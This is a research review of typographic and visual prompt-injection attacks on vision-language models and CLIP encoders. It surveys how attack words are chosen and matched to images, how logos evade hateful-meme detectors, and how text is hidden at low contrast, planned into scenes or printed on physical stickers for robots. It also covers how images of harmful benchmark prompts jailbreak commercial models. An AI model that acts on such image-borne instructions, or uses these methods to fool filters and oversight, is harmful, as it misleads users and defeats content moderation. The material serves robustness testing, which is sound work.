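Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues found that this made little difference to M-Attack's success rate, which was 37% on Claude 3.7 and 35% on the version with extended thinking. On Gemini 2.0 the rate was 78%, compared with 81% on its thinking version. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a similarly small change for VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 64% to 60%.

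Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the attacks' success. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort. They conclude that reasoning can amplify the error, but a six-point difference is too small to support this without a large sample.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning fails to help because it happens in text, after the same vision components have processed the image. If those components produce the features of a sheep, the language model has little information to indicate otherwise. But some evidence of tampering can survive. Seed 2.0 described one attacked image as distorted and glitched, though it also reported the boats from the target. The prompts in these tests asked for a description of the image, so the results do not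 show how well a model would detect manipulation if asked to look for it.

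## Choosing which words to put on which image

In a typographic attack on a single picture, the attacker can try many words and keep the one that works best. An attack on a whole collection is harder to hide, because a moderator will soon notice 500 pictures with "pizza" written on each and filter for the word. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang and colleagues therefore ask how to attack a set of images without using any word twice.

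The choice of attack text then becomes a matching problem. The attacker has n images and n words, and must give each image a different word so that as many pairs as possible fool the model. Giving one image its best word may reduce the number of successful pairs if that word would have been more useful on another image.

### Three ways to judge a pair

The victim model is OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an openly trained version of CLIP. Wang and colleagues kept the 30,940 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. The attack texts are the 579 one-word labels among ImageNet's thousand classes. Each word appears eight times on a picture, always at the same positions.

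The study uses CLIP embeddings only to decide which text goes with which image. It does not optimise the text's position, although *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites it as an example of using CLIP embeddings to optimise attack placement.

Three quantities might help with that decision:

- The effectiveness of a word is the share of images that the model assigns to the word's class once the word is on them. It depends only on the word.
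- The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the true label of the unaltered image. It depends only on the image.
- The similarity of a pair is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the word. It depends on both.

Effectiveness takes by far the most computation to measure. Trying each of 579 words on each of 30,940 images means generating about 18 million attacked images, whereas measuring similarity requires only one embedding per image and one per word.

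Wang and colleagues sorted the words into three groups by effectiveness (below 5%, between 5% and 20%, and above 20%). In every group, attacks succeeded less often on images the model had classified with high confidence, and more often when the word and the image were similar.

### Comparing the strategies

They then tested five ways of pairing on five sets of 579 images, with each image in a set coming from a different class.

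| Strategy | Order of the images | Word each image gets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | any unused word | baseline |
| Strong words first | most confident first | most effective unused word | close to the baseline |
| Weak words first | most confident first | least effective unused word | lower than with strong words first |
| Similarity | random | most similar unused word | well above the baseline |
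| Similarity with priority | most confident first | most similar unused word | about the same as similarity alone |

The abstract reports that matching by similarity improved success by 21% over random pairing, but does not specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Serving the highest-confidence images first made no measurable difference.

It may seem odd that knowing the strongest words is so little help. The reason lies in the rule against repetition. Suppose that the chance of success were simply aᵢ + b_w, where aᵢ is how easy image i is to attack and b_w is how strong word w is. Every strategy uses each image once and each word once, so the expected number of successes is

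Σᵢ aᵢ + Σ_w b_w

whatever the pairing. A strategy can beat random pairing only if some words suit some images better than others, and similarity is the only one of the three quantities that measures this directly. Strong words did have some extra value on difficult images, since the reverse pairing did worse, but not enough to lift the result much above random.

The same rule isolates the effect of similarity because all five strategies attack the same images with the same words. Easier images or stronger words therefore cannot explain the gain.

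Wang and colleagues also relaxed the rule, letting each word appear up to ten times. The attacker then needs only 58 different words for 579 images, so weak words can be dropped. Success rates rose for both strategies tested. They rose more steeply for the strategy based on effectiveness, but the one based on similarity had the higher success rate throughout. A tester who assumes an inattentive moderator can therefore expect higher success rates than under the strict rule.

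### Why a nearby word works better

An added word pulls the picture's embedding towards its own, so if the two are already close, a short move is enough to carry the picture into the neighbouring class. Ignoring third labels, the attack succeeds when

rise in similarity to the attack text + fall in similarity to the true label > original gap between them

The earlier photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". Suppose that adding any word to the image raises its similarity to that word by 0.06 and lowers its similarity to "dog" by 0.02. If the added word is "cat", the combined shift of 0.08 exceeds the gap of 0.05, so the image becomes more similar to "cat" (0.28) than to "dog" (0.25). Adding a word such as "tractor" would shift the similarities by the same amounts, but the attack would fail because the similarity to "tractor" starts at 0.12 and would reach only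 0.18.

If this explanation is right, the additional mistakes should mostly be targeted successes, in which the model answers with the attack text. Targeted successes did make up a larger share of all misclassifications under the two similarity strategies than under the others.

The explanation does not cover images assigned to a third class, one that matched neither the picture nor the word. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the word's meaning or its mere presence causes these errors. Testing blank patches of the same size in the same places would show how many of them come from covering part of the picture.

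A word can also be close to an image in the embedding space but unrelated to it in meaning. The method gave a dragonfly the word "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and a baseball the word "ballplayer", both of which a person might have thought of. But it gave a pizza the word "sidewinder", a kind of snake, and the model classified the pizza as a sidewinder with a probability of 0.99. The published illustration lists similarities of 0.73 to 0.96 for these pairs, far above the usual 0.2 to 0.3 between a photograph and its correct label. The listed similarities are presumably rescaled, so a tester should not use them as thresholds.

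A drawback of choosing nearby words is that many of the resulting errors are minor. Calling a dragonfly a butterfly counts as a success in this experiment but would matter little to most users. Someone testing a content filter should first restrict the word list to labels that would change the filter's decision, then pick the most similar of those.

### A small matching example

The similarity strategies are greedy, meaning they choose words for one image at a time. This can produce a worse set of pairs than considering all the images together. Here are invented similarities for three images and three words.

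| Image | "lime" | "orange" | "cello" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Tennis ball | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Violin | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

A greedy attacker who starts with the lemon gives it "lime". The tennis ball then gets "orange" because "lime" is taken, and the violin gets "cello". The total similarity is 0.26 + 0.17 + 0.27 = 0.70. The best of the six possible assignments gives "orange" to the lemon and "lime" to the tennis ball, for a total of 0.25 + 0.23 + 0.27 = 0.75. This swap lowers the lemon's similarity by only 0.01 and raises the tennis ball's by 0.06. If an attack needed a similarity of at least 0.20 to work, the greedy pairing would fool the model on two images and the best assignment on all three. Random pairing would average a total of 0.56.

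The order also matters. If the tennis ball had gone first, the greedy method would have found the best assignment. Assigning words to the highest-confidence images first is one attempt at a good order, but confidence doesn't measure how much worse an image's second choice would be.

With 579 images, there are far too many possible assignments to check them all, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm can quickly find the one with the highest total similarity. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the cube of the number of images, which is about 190 million here. None of the five strategies does this, so the reported gain may understate the gain possible from using similarity. A tester could also improve the objective by estimating from trial attacks how the chance of success depends on similarity, then maximising the expected number of successes instead of the total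 similarity.

### Using CLIP's choices against a larger model

Wang and colleagues also tried the pairs on InstructBLIP, an LVLM whose vision encoder resembles CLIP. They wrote the attack text once, in white space at the top of the image, and asked the model to choose between it and the true label. Accuracy fell from 62% to 49% with random words, and from 63% to 39% with words matched by CLIP similarity.

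Guessing between two answers would give 50% accuracy. The model did no better than guessing with random words and worse with matched words, which means it was following the text. The similar words might have been harder alternatives even without the attack, but the nearly equal clean accuracies rule this out as the main cause.

The study reports targeted success rates of 51% with random words and 61% with matched words, but these include images that InstructBLIP already got wrong. Of the answers that were originally correct, the attack overturned at least 21% with random words and at least 38% with matched words. This is good evidence that CLIP can be used to choose words for attacking a related model, but weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because users rarely give a model exactly two possible answers with one of them written on the image.

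### Asking a model for the most confusing answer

An attacker can also ask an LVLM for the attack text. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024) tests two kinds of request. The first asks the model to name the class most similar to the correct one. The second asks it to recommend the most confusing text, and the model returns a wrong class and a phrase meant to make that class believable. For a photograph of an old Volkswagen, for example, the text named an Audi and presented the dated look as a deliberate revival of an old design.

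They compared these with a random class and with the class that CLIP retrieves as most similar, using five datasets of closely related classes, such as dog and cat breeds or aircraft models. The text went into white margins above and below the picture, so it didn't cover any of it. The table gives accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Victim model | No text | Random class | CLIP's nearest class | Class named by LLaVA | Class and description by GPT-4V |
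|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 50.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT4-2 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Average | 52.9% | 36.4% | 25.9% | 27.9% | 19.7% |

Accuracy is low even without text because each question listed the wrong classes from all the methods as possible answers.

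For choosing a single class, CLIP similarity did slightly better on average than asking LLaVA, and it was stronger on four of the five datasets. The large exception was when LLaVA itself was the target, since its own suggestions fooled it more often than CLIP's did. A model may be able to identify the classes it tends to confuse, but one case is weak evidence. CLIP also needs much less compute. A tester who needs only class names has no strong reason to ask an LVLM for them.

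Adding a description makes the attack stronger. To test whether this was just the effect of more text, Qraitem and colleagues swapped in descriptions written for other images. On GPT-4V, which is more capable than the other models, a mismatched description worked no better than none. On the others, it still strengthened the attack, though less than the right description did.

These attacks don't prevent the same wrong label from appearing on many images. LLaVA chooses a class for its similarity to the correct one, so every picture of a beagle is likely to get the same wrong breed. To avoid repeats across a collection, the attacker would need to ask for several candidates per class and then match them to the images.

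The method still works on newer models. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested the self-generated attacks and measured accuracies of 17.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, 11.3% for LLaVA-OneVision, 4.5% for InternVL3.5 and 54.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Replacing the misleading words with unrelated ones raised these figures by 22 to 47 points, so at least that much of the loss came from the text, not the difficulty of the pictures.

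Lu and colleagues also provide direct evidence that testers should pay attention to wording. On 600 attacked images from three benchmarks, two open models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text without changing its wording raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

In a further test, text unrelated to the user's question had little effect, whether or not it was related to the picture. Similarity to the image is therefore not enough to make text effective against an LVLM. If the question is about the colour of a car, the attack text should name a wrong colour, however similar the word "truck" is to the image. This problem did not arise in the matching experiments, because all 579 words were possible answers.

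### From words to logos

The attack texts described so far all name a wrong answer, so a defender who knows the list of classes can search for them. Logos and other graphics are harder to anticipate. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) looked for logos that CLIP associates with unrelated ideas. They used CLIP to pick out about 87,000 logos from CC12M, a public collection of web images with captions. They pasted each logo into the corner of test images and recorded how often the model gave a chosen answer.

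Some associations have a visible cause, such as the red, green and blue in an organisation's emblem that led the model to mistake a parking meter for a traffic light. But the logos that pushed CLIP-based detectors of hateful memes towards "harmless" had no clear connection with harmlessness. When memes carried enough of these logos, two of the three detectors came close to random accuracy and missed nearly all the hateful memes.

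Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, extended the search to three kinds of material: text that does not exactly match any class name, graphics containing text, and graphics without text. For each target class, the search works as follows:

1. Paste each candidate at random places on a small set of images from other classes, about ten per class.
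2. Count how often the model answers with the target class.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest counts, and then look for the best position for each.

Unlike the matching study, this one optimises position. It also counts an attack as successful only if the model still classifies the image correctly when a plain mask covers the same area, which excludes errors caused by hiding part of the picture.

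Many of the most effective texts are near-spellings, such as "senors" for "senior", "J^P^N" for "Japan" and "BING" for "Boeing". A filter that looks for exact class names would miss them. Text was the most effective material, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without. Success rates reached 90% in some settings, and combining text with a graphic raised them to nearly 100% in some cases. Material found using one model also worked on others, with success rates of up to 90%, but the rates fell most when the second model was a SigLIP encoder.

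This search ranks candidates by measured effectiveness. That measure was of little use in the matching experiment, where the attacker had to use every candidate. Here the attacker can keep a few dozen strong candidates out of 87,000 for each target class and rotate through them, which limits repetition without resorting to weak ones. Testing each candidate on even ten images takes 870,000 queries for one target class, so a tester would run the search on an open encoder and rely on transfer to reach a commercial model.

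The latest work alters the graphic itself. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser recolours the inside of a familiar logo but leaves its outline intact.

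## Choosing where the words go and how they are displayed

Even a well-chosen attack text fails if its letters are too small or faint for the model to recognise, or if preprocessing crops them out. A test of typographic attacks therefore has to cover the words' position, size, colour, opacity and contrast with the background. It also has to cover both words overlaid on a finished image and words physically present in the scene.

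### Size, opacity and colour

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest measurements. Its dataset, TypoD, pairs pictures with questions about objects, colours, quantities and everyday knowledge. The researchers printed a wrong answer on each picture and asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP to choose from a list of options. Without added text, each model correctly named the object in 97.8% of 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their accuracy on the same task with text added, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

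| Display setting | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-pixel letters | 81.2% | 97.6% |
| 6-pixel letters | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| 9-pixel letters | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 12-pixel letters | 42.6% | 72.8% |
| 15-pixel letters | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| 20% opacity | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| 40% opacity | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| 60% opacity | 50.8% | 80.8% |
| 80% opacity | 40.2% | 69.8% |
| 100% opacity | 39.6% | 61.6% |

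Larger letters mislead both models more, but the size at which the damage begins differs. A size in pixels also means little without the size of the picture. If the encoder shrinks an image from S pixels wide to R pixels, letters of height h shrink to

h · R / S

LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, so 15-pixel letters on a 1,500-pixel photograph shrink to about 3 pixels high. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, avoid this problem by setting the font size as a fraction of the image's shorter side. They attacked two LVLMs trained to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. The average success rate was 22.7% at a fraction of 0.02, 32.4% at 0.04, 34.3% at 0.06 and 36.6% at 0.10. Most of the gain came from doubling the fraction from 0.02 to 0.04, and text at the largest size often failed to render properly.

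Written instructions seem to need large letters too. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested eight instructions that had worked well in earlier trials. They succeeded in 27% of 800 queries at a font scale of 0.25 and in 38% at 0.30, and the study treats anything smaller as unreliable.

More opaque text also misleads both models more. The effect on LLaVA-1.5 levels off at about 80% opacity, but InstructBLIP's accuracy falls by another 8 points between 80% and 100%. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, attack success rose from 12.5% at 5% opacity to 30.4% at 40%, and then only to 34.3% at 95%. The TypoD paper's text reports a 16.6% drop in accuracy at 20% opacity, which does not match the drops of 0.2 and 3 points in its detailed results for object recognition.

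The effect of colour is harder to interpret because the same colour stands out on one picture and disappears on another. On the object questions, white and light yellow were among the colours that lowered both models' accuracy most, while dark yellow and dark orange were among those that lowered it least. LLaVA's accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 58.8% depending on the colour, and InstructBLIP's from 64.4% to 86.0%. But on the counting questions, black text did the most damage to both models, possibly because pictures of objects to count more often have pale backgrounds. A tester should therefore record the contrast between the letters and the pixels around them, which TypoD does not measure. Lee and colleagues keep contrast high by choosing black or white letters according to the brightness of the background.

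Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the text by giving it a colour that blends into the background. But faint text had little effect in their own opacity tests, which is a reason to doubt this would work. *Image-based Prompt Injection* tested two ways of blending text into the picture, and both performed poorly because the model could no longer read the words reliably.

### Fixed and random positions

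TypoD divides each picture into a grid of four rows and four columns. On the object questions, moving the text around this grid changed InstructBLIP's accuracy only between 62.8% and 70.6%, but LLaVA's varied from 39.2% to 63.4%. LLaVA's accuracy depended mostly on the column, averaging about 60% with text in the left or right column and 45% with text in the middle two, whereas outer and inner rows differed by only 4 points. CLIP's standard preprocessing keeps a central square and cuts off the sides of landscape photographs, which would produce this pattern. Cheng and colleagues do not test this explanation, so a replication should check what the encoder receives after cropping.

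The best position is different for other models. Lee and colleagues compared six positions along the top and bottom edges, and average success varied only from 34.3% to 37.9%, but the bottom centre was the best position against one of their two detectors and the second worst against the other. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions in the image instead of wrong answers. They put a single line at the top and found other positions less effective.

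Placing words at fixed coordinates makes a test easy to repeat, but a word in the centre may hide the object. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) avoids this by squeezing the picture to 80% of its height or width and writing a random word in the freed strip. It picks one of the four sides at random, so the results do not depend on a single position. The squeezing distorts the picture slightly, and a control with an empty strip would show whether this affects the results.

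None of these methods uses an embedding to choose where the words go. A tester who tries 16 positions on each image and keeps the best one gives the attacker 16 attempts per image, so the tester should also report the success rate for a position chosen in advance.

### Searching for a place to hide legible words

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, looks for places where a model can read the text but a person is likely to overlook it. The attack combines the two families described earlier by drawing legible words within a perturbation budget. It works as follows:

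1. Find which pixels the words would cover at a given font size.
2. Measure how uniform the colour is under that shape at different positions in the picture.
3. At the most uniform position, change the red, green and blue values of the letters' pixels by ε.
4. Add further copies at other positions without letting them overlap.

If the font size is not fixed, the search starts with large letters and shrinks them until it finds an area that is uniform enough. Plain sky or a blank wall works well because a faint outline remains readable there, while fur or leaves would break it up.

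Zhu tested the attack on LLaVA-NeXT-72B with 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to pick the breed from four options. The hidden text was an instruction not to describe the image and to name a particular wrong breed. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 91.0%. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer.

| Budget | One copy | Four copies | Eight copies | Best transferred pixel perturbation |
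|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 26.6% | 35.2% | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 48.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 69.4% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 12.6% |

Each result for text is the best of five font sizes, so an attacker who had to choose the size in advance would probably do worse. The perturbations in the last column came from PGD on the vision encoder that LLaVA-NeXT-72B shares with a smaller model. This attack did not use the random crops and multiple encoders that make newer attacks transfer well, so the comparison does not show that hidden text works better than the strongest pixel attacks.

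The search for a position uses only colour and ignores what the region means to the model or the user's question. Only the comparison attack uses an embedding. Zhu calls the search heuristic. The reported settings vary the budget, the font size and the number of copies, so they do not show how much the search improves on a random position. The attack also depends on the model following written instructions. In a preliminary test on one tiger picture, the smaller models could read a simple instruction but did not follow it.

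### Planning the scene with a language model

A word floating over a photograph looks suspicious, and nobody could reproduce it in a real room. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, have a language model choose a place where writing would look normal. They began by placing a wrong answer at points 10 pixels apart on two pictures and measuring how strongly LLaVA-1.5 came to prefer it. The effect was greatest near the object in question. For a question about the colour of a towel, for instance, the best place for the word "gray" was around the towel. Two pictures are too few to establish a rule, but SceneTAP builds this idea into its instructions. It has three stages:

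1. **Understanding the scene.** A segmentation model divides the picture into numbered regions and discards those too small for text. GPT-4o receives the picture, the numbered regions, the question and the correct answer, and identifies the details that matter to the question.
2. **Planning.** GPT-4o chooses a wrong answer of one to three words and a region on or near the object. It then reviews the plan, moving text that would hide the relevant detail or that sits on an unlikely surface such as grass, water or a face.
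3. **Integration.** GPT-4o writes a caption such as "The word 'veggies' is written on the wall above the freezer", and TextDiffuser, an image generator designed to draw text, adds the word to the chosen region.

Cao and colleagues compared SceneTAP with text in the centre and text in the margin. They tested the attacks on GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, using two-choice questions from TypoD, driving questions from LingoQA, and 500 general questions from VQAv2.

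| Average share of wrong answers | No text | Centre | Margin | SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions, four models | 12.4% | 29.1% | 26.5% | 44.3% |
| Open-ended questions, four models | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 62.1% |
| All questions, GPT-4o only | 15.8% | 23.4% | 19.1% | 33.8% |

The open-ended results need care because nearly half of the answers already counted as successes without any attack, as the first column shows. SceneTAP added about 15 points to that baseline. The two-choice questions give cleaner evidence about display because every method had to use the same wrong answer, so SceneTAP's lead there comes from where and how it draws the word. The averages are approximate because MiniGPT-v2's published figures for colour and counting questions are identical in all four conditions, which looks like a copying error.

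SceneTAP does not always perform best. On object questions put to LLaVA-1.5, it succeeded on 39.4% of images, compared with 43.8% for text placed in the centre, which may have helped by covering part of the object. In a further test on LLaVA, placing the text according to context worked better than placing it in the centre. Revising the plan to look more natural slightly reduced this gain, and drawing the word with TextDiffuser raised success again.

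Cao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to score how natural the text looked on ten criteria, such as lighting, perspective and a suitable surface. SceneTAP averaged between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10, depending on the dataset, and the simpler methods never exceeded 3.3. GPT-4o had planned the text using some of the same criteria, so ratings by people would be better evidence.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective on pictures without a suitable surface for writing, such as natural scenery, where added text looks out of place. They give no separate success rate for these pictures, but suggest first adding an object that could plausibly carry writing. Dropping pictures for which the planner finds no good surface would inflate the success rate, so a tester should count them.

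### Whether an embedding could choose the position

SceneTAP does not use a contrastive embedding to choose the position either, and no published method appears to rank positions directly by embedding similarity. The closest is the search for web artifacts by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, which tries different positions and keeps those that most often produce the wrong answer. When the victim is CLIP, those answers depend on embedding similarities, but the search only counts how often they are wrong.

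Such a ranking would be easy to compute. Write x(t, p) for image x with attack text t at position p, and y for the true label. A natural score is

score(p) = cos( f(x(t, p)), g(t) ) − cos( f(x(t, p)), g(y) )

For a zero-shot classifier with only these two labels, the attack succeeds whenever the score is positive. Scoring TypoD's 16 positions would take 16 passes through the image encoder per picture. The score would be less accurate for an LVLM, because it is calculated without the user's question and the best position varies from model to model. A tester could check its accuracy by comparing the score's ranking of positions with measured success on a few hundred images.

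### Handwritten notes and their digital copies

Most of these experiments use digital text because it is easy to produce. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested whether digital text gives the same results as real writing. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes bearing an unrelated handwritten word. The benchmark contains 1,162 photographs, with 660 kinds of object and 206 attack texts.

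Each photograph comes in three versions. The first is the original. In the second, the note's colour covers the writing, leaving the note blank. In the third, the same word appears on the note in a standard printed font and the original ink colour. The blank note is a control, because any difference from the first version must come from the writing and not the note.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive encoders on these images, with the object's name and the attack text as the two possible labels. Handwriting lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and digital text by about 36. These averages include 13 encoders trained on small datasets, whose accuracy hardly changed. Some of them classified poorly even without the attack text, so their stability is little evidence of robustness. Without these 13, the average drop for handwriting would be about 30 points.

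Results for individual models vary widely:

| Model | Blank note | Handwriting | Digital text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
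| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Here too, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture. An encoder's resistance varied with its training data but showed no clear relation to its number of parameters. One ViT-B/16 design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten images, depending on which public dataset OpenCLIP's developers had trained it on.

Westerhoff and colleagues' image-by-image counts only partly support their conclusion that digital attacks closely mirror real ones. For encoders that scored above 90% with blank notes, digital and handwritten text had the same outcome on 85% of images on average, compared with about 53% expected by chance. Digital text succeeded on 95% of the images where handwriting did, but handwriting failed on 31% of the images where digital text succeeded. A digital test of an encoder therefore finds nearly all the real weaknesses but overstates their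 number.

For the LVLMs the agreement was 81%, compared with about 61% expected by chance. Digital text fooled the model on only 62% of the photographs where handwriting did, so a test using only digital text would have missed the rest. Gemma 3 12B is the clearest example, with accuracy almost 13 points lower for handwriting than for print.

The comparison is also limited mainly to handwriting versus a printed font, because the digital words sit on real notes in real photographs. It does not compare white letters laid over the middle of a picture, as in TypoD, with a printed sign in a room.

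### Printed labels in front of a moving camera

A robot sees a label from changing angles and distances, often with something in the way. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied this in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes. The robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to another place. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the expected route, closer to the robot's starting point than the object was.

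According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the robot's standard software does not use CLIP to label objects and is not vulnerable to such stickers. They added a CLIP layer to represent robots that use it. For every object the robot detects, CLIP compares a crop of the camera image with the name of the goal. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.28, the robot marks that object as its goal on a map of the home. Other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25, and the real goal scored 0.28 to 0.30. Stickers scored in the same range as the real goal, so raising the threshold would have excluded both.

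The robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In 37 of them it took the sticker. In the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the crop around the knife included the writing behind it. The robot used its stored map to reach for an item and did not check the label again, so one misreading was enough to make it pick up the wrong item.

The 59 trials are the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot could do the task without an attack, at least up to putting the object down. For similar homes and tasks, the attack's estimated success rate has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 78%. Iranmanesh and Liu placed the stickers at camera height, unobstructed and facing the expected route, although they describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled. They attribute the 19 failures to viewing angle, obstruction and stickers that were not clearly visible in the crop.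 An overlay at a fixed place on a still image has none of these problems, so tests that use one will tend to overstate how often a label in a room would succeed.

There is less evidence from real scenes. Cao and colleagues printed SceneTAP's words, stuck them up in four scenes and misled several models, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put printed instructions in front of a ground vehicle with a camera. They report success above 80% as distance, lighting, text rotation and motion blur varied. In simulation, their attack succeeded between 70% and 98% of the time across models and tasks. They chose instructions that models could read reliably, and places likely to attract the model's attention without looking odd. In describing the method, they say that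 attention guided the placement, and they do not mention embedding similarity.

A tester can imitate some of these conditions before printing anything. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who study whether embedding distance predicts an attack's success, rotate digital text by 30 and 90 degrees, blur it, add noise and halve its contrast. Words that fail under such changes are unlikely to work on a wall, and any that still work need to be tested in photographs taken from several distances and angles, with a blank sign of the same size as the control.

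## Predicting attack success from embedding distance

Testing every rendering of a typographic attack on a commercial model takes many queries. Ranking the images with an open encoder first, and sending only those most likely to succeed, would reduce the number. Balakrishnan and colleagues studied a possible score for this ranking, the distance between the embedding of an image of some words and the embedding of the words themselves. They report that it correlates strongly with attack success on four LVLMs. Judging from their figures, however, the score mainly separates legible text from illegible text and is a poor guide to which legible images will work.

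### How far an image is from its own text

The attacks in this study are images of prompts meant to make a model help with something harmful, rather than photographs with wrong labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 such prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public safety benchmark. They printed each prompt in black on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and asked the model to follow the instructions in the image. They used twelve font sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels. At 20 pixels, they also compared ten versions of the image, the plain one and nine with changes such as blur, noise and rotation.

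The victim models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. GPT-4o also judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained anything useful for the harmful purpose, even alongside a warning.

For a prompt p and its image I, the distance is

d(p, I) = ‖ f(I)/‖f(I)‖ − g(p)/‖g(p)‖ ‖

where f and g are the image and text encoders and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Because both embeddings are scaled to length 1, d² = 2 − 2 cos( f(I), g(p) ). A small distance therefore means a high cosine similarity, and the two give the same ranking.

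Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the distance with two embedding models. In JinaCLIP, a CLIP-family model, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding, it fell from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 pixels.

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between average distance d and attack success rate a across the font sizes:

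r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

A value of −1 would mean that success rises in a perfectly straight line as distance falls. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all with p < 0.01.

### What the correlation rests on

Although the study used 1,000 prompts, each of these correlations is calculated from only twelve pairs of averages, one pair for each font size. They show that font sizes with a lower average distance have a higher average success rate, but not whether distance can be used to predict which of two images in the same font size is more dangerous.

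Text at the two smallest of the twelve sizes, 6 and 8 pixels, is also hard to read. Attacks on Mistral succeeded 15.0% of the time at 6 pixels, 67.9% at 8, and between 72.6% and 75.5% at the larger sizes. For Claude, the rates were 1.2% at 6 pixels, 10.5% at 8, and between 16.4% and 21.6% at the larger sizes.

The table shows the correlations without those two sizes. The correlations for 10 to 28 pixels are new calculations from the published averages; Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report them.

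| Victim model | JinaCLIP, all 12 sizes | JinaCLIP, 10–28 pixels | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all 12 sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10–28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 | −0.84 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 | −0.81 | +0.46 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.59 |

With ten points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to reach p < 0.05. Only Claude's +0.80 does, and it has the wrong sign, since success was higher where the distance was larger. It also falls to +0.40 when the images with 10-pixel text are excluded.

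Dropping the smallest sizes narrows the range of distances, which would weaken the correlation even for a good predictor. But nearly three fifths of JinaCLIP's total fall in distance happens between 10 and 28 pixels, where attack success hardly changes. Qwen3-VL-Embedding's distance falls most between 6 and 8 pixels, where the text starts to become readable, which probably explains its stronger correlations.

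The negative values for Qwen3-VL-4B may reflect a real trend, but the data are too noisy to tell. The model's attack success rate at 20 pixels is 48.2% in the font-size results and 43.4% in the image-condition results, which use the same setting as a baseline. That difference of almost 5 points is most of the range between its highest and lowest success rates at readable font sizes.

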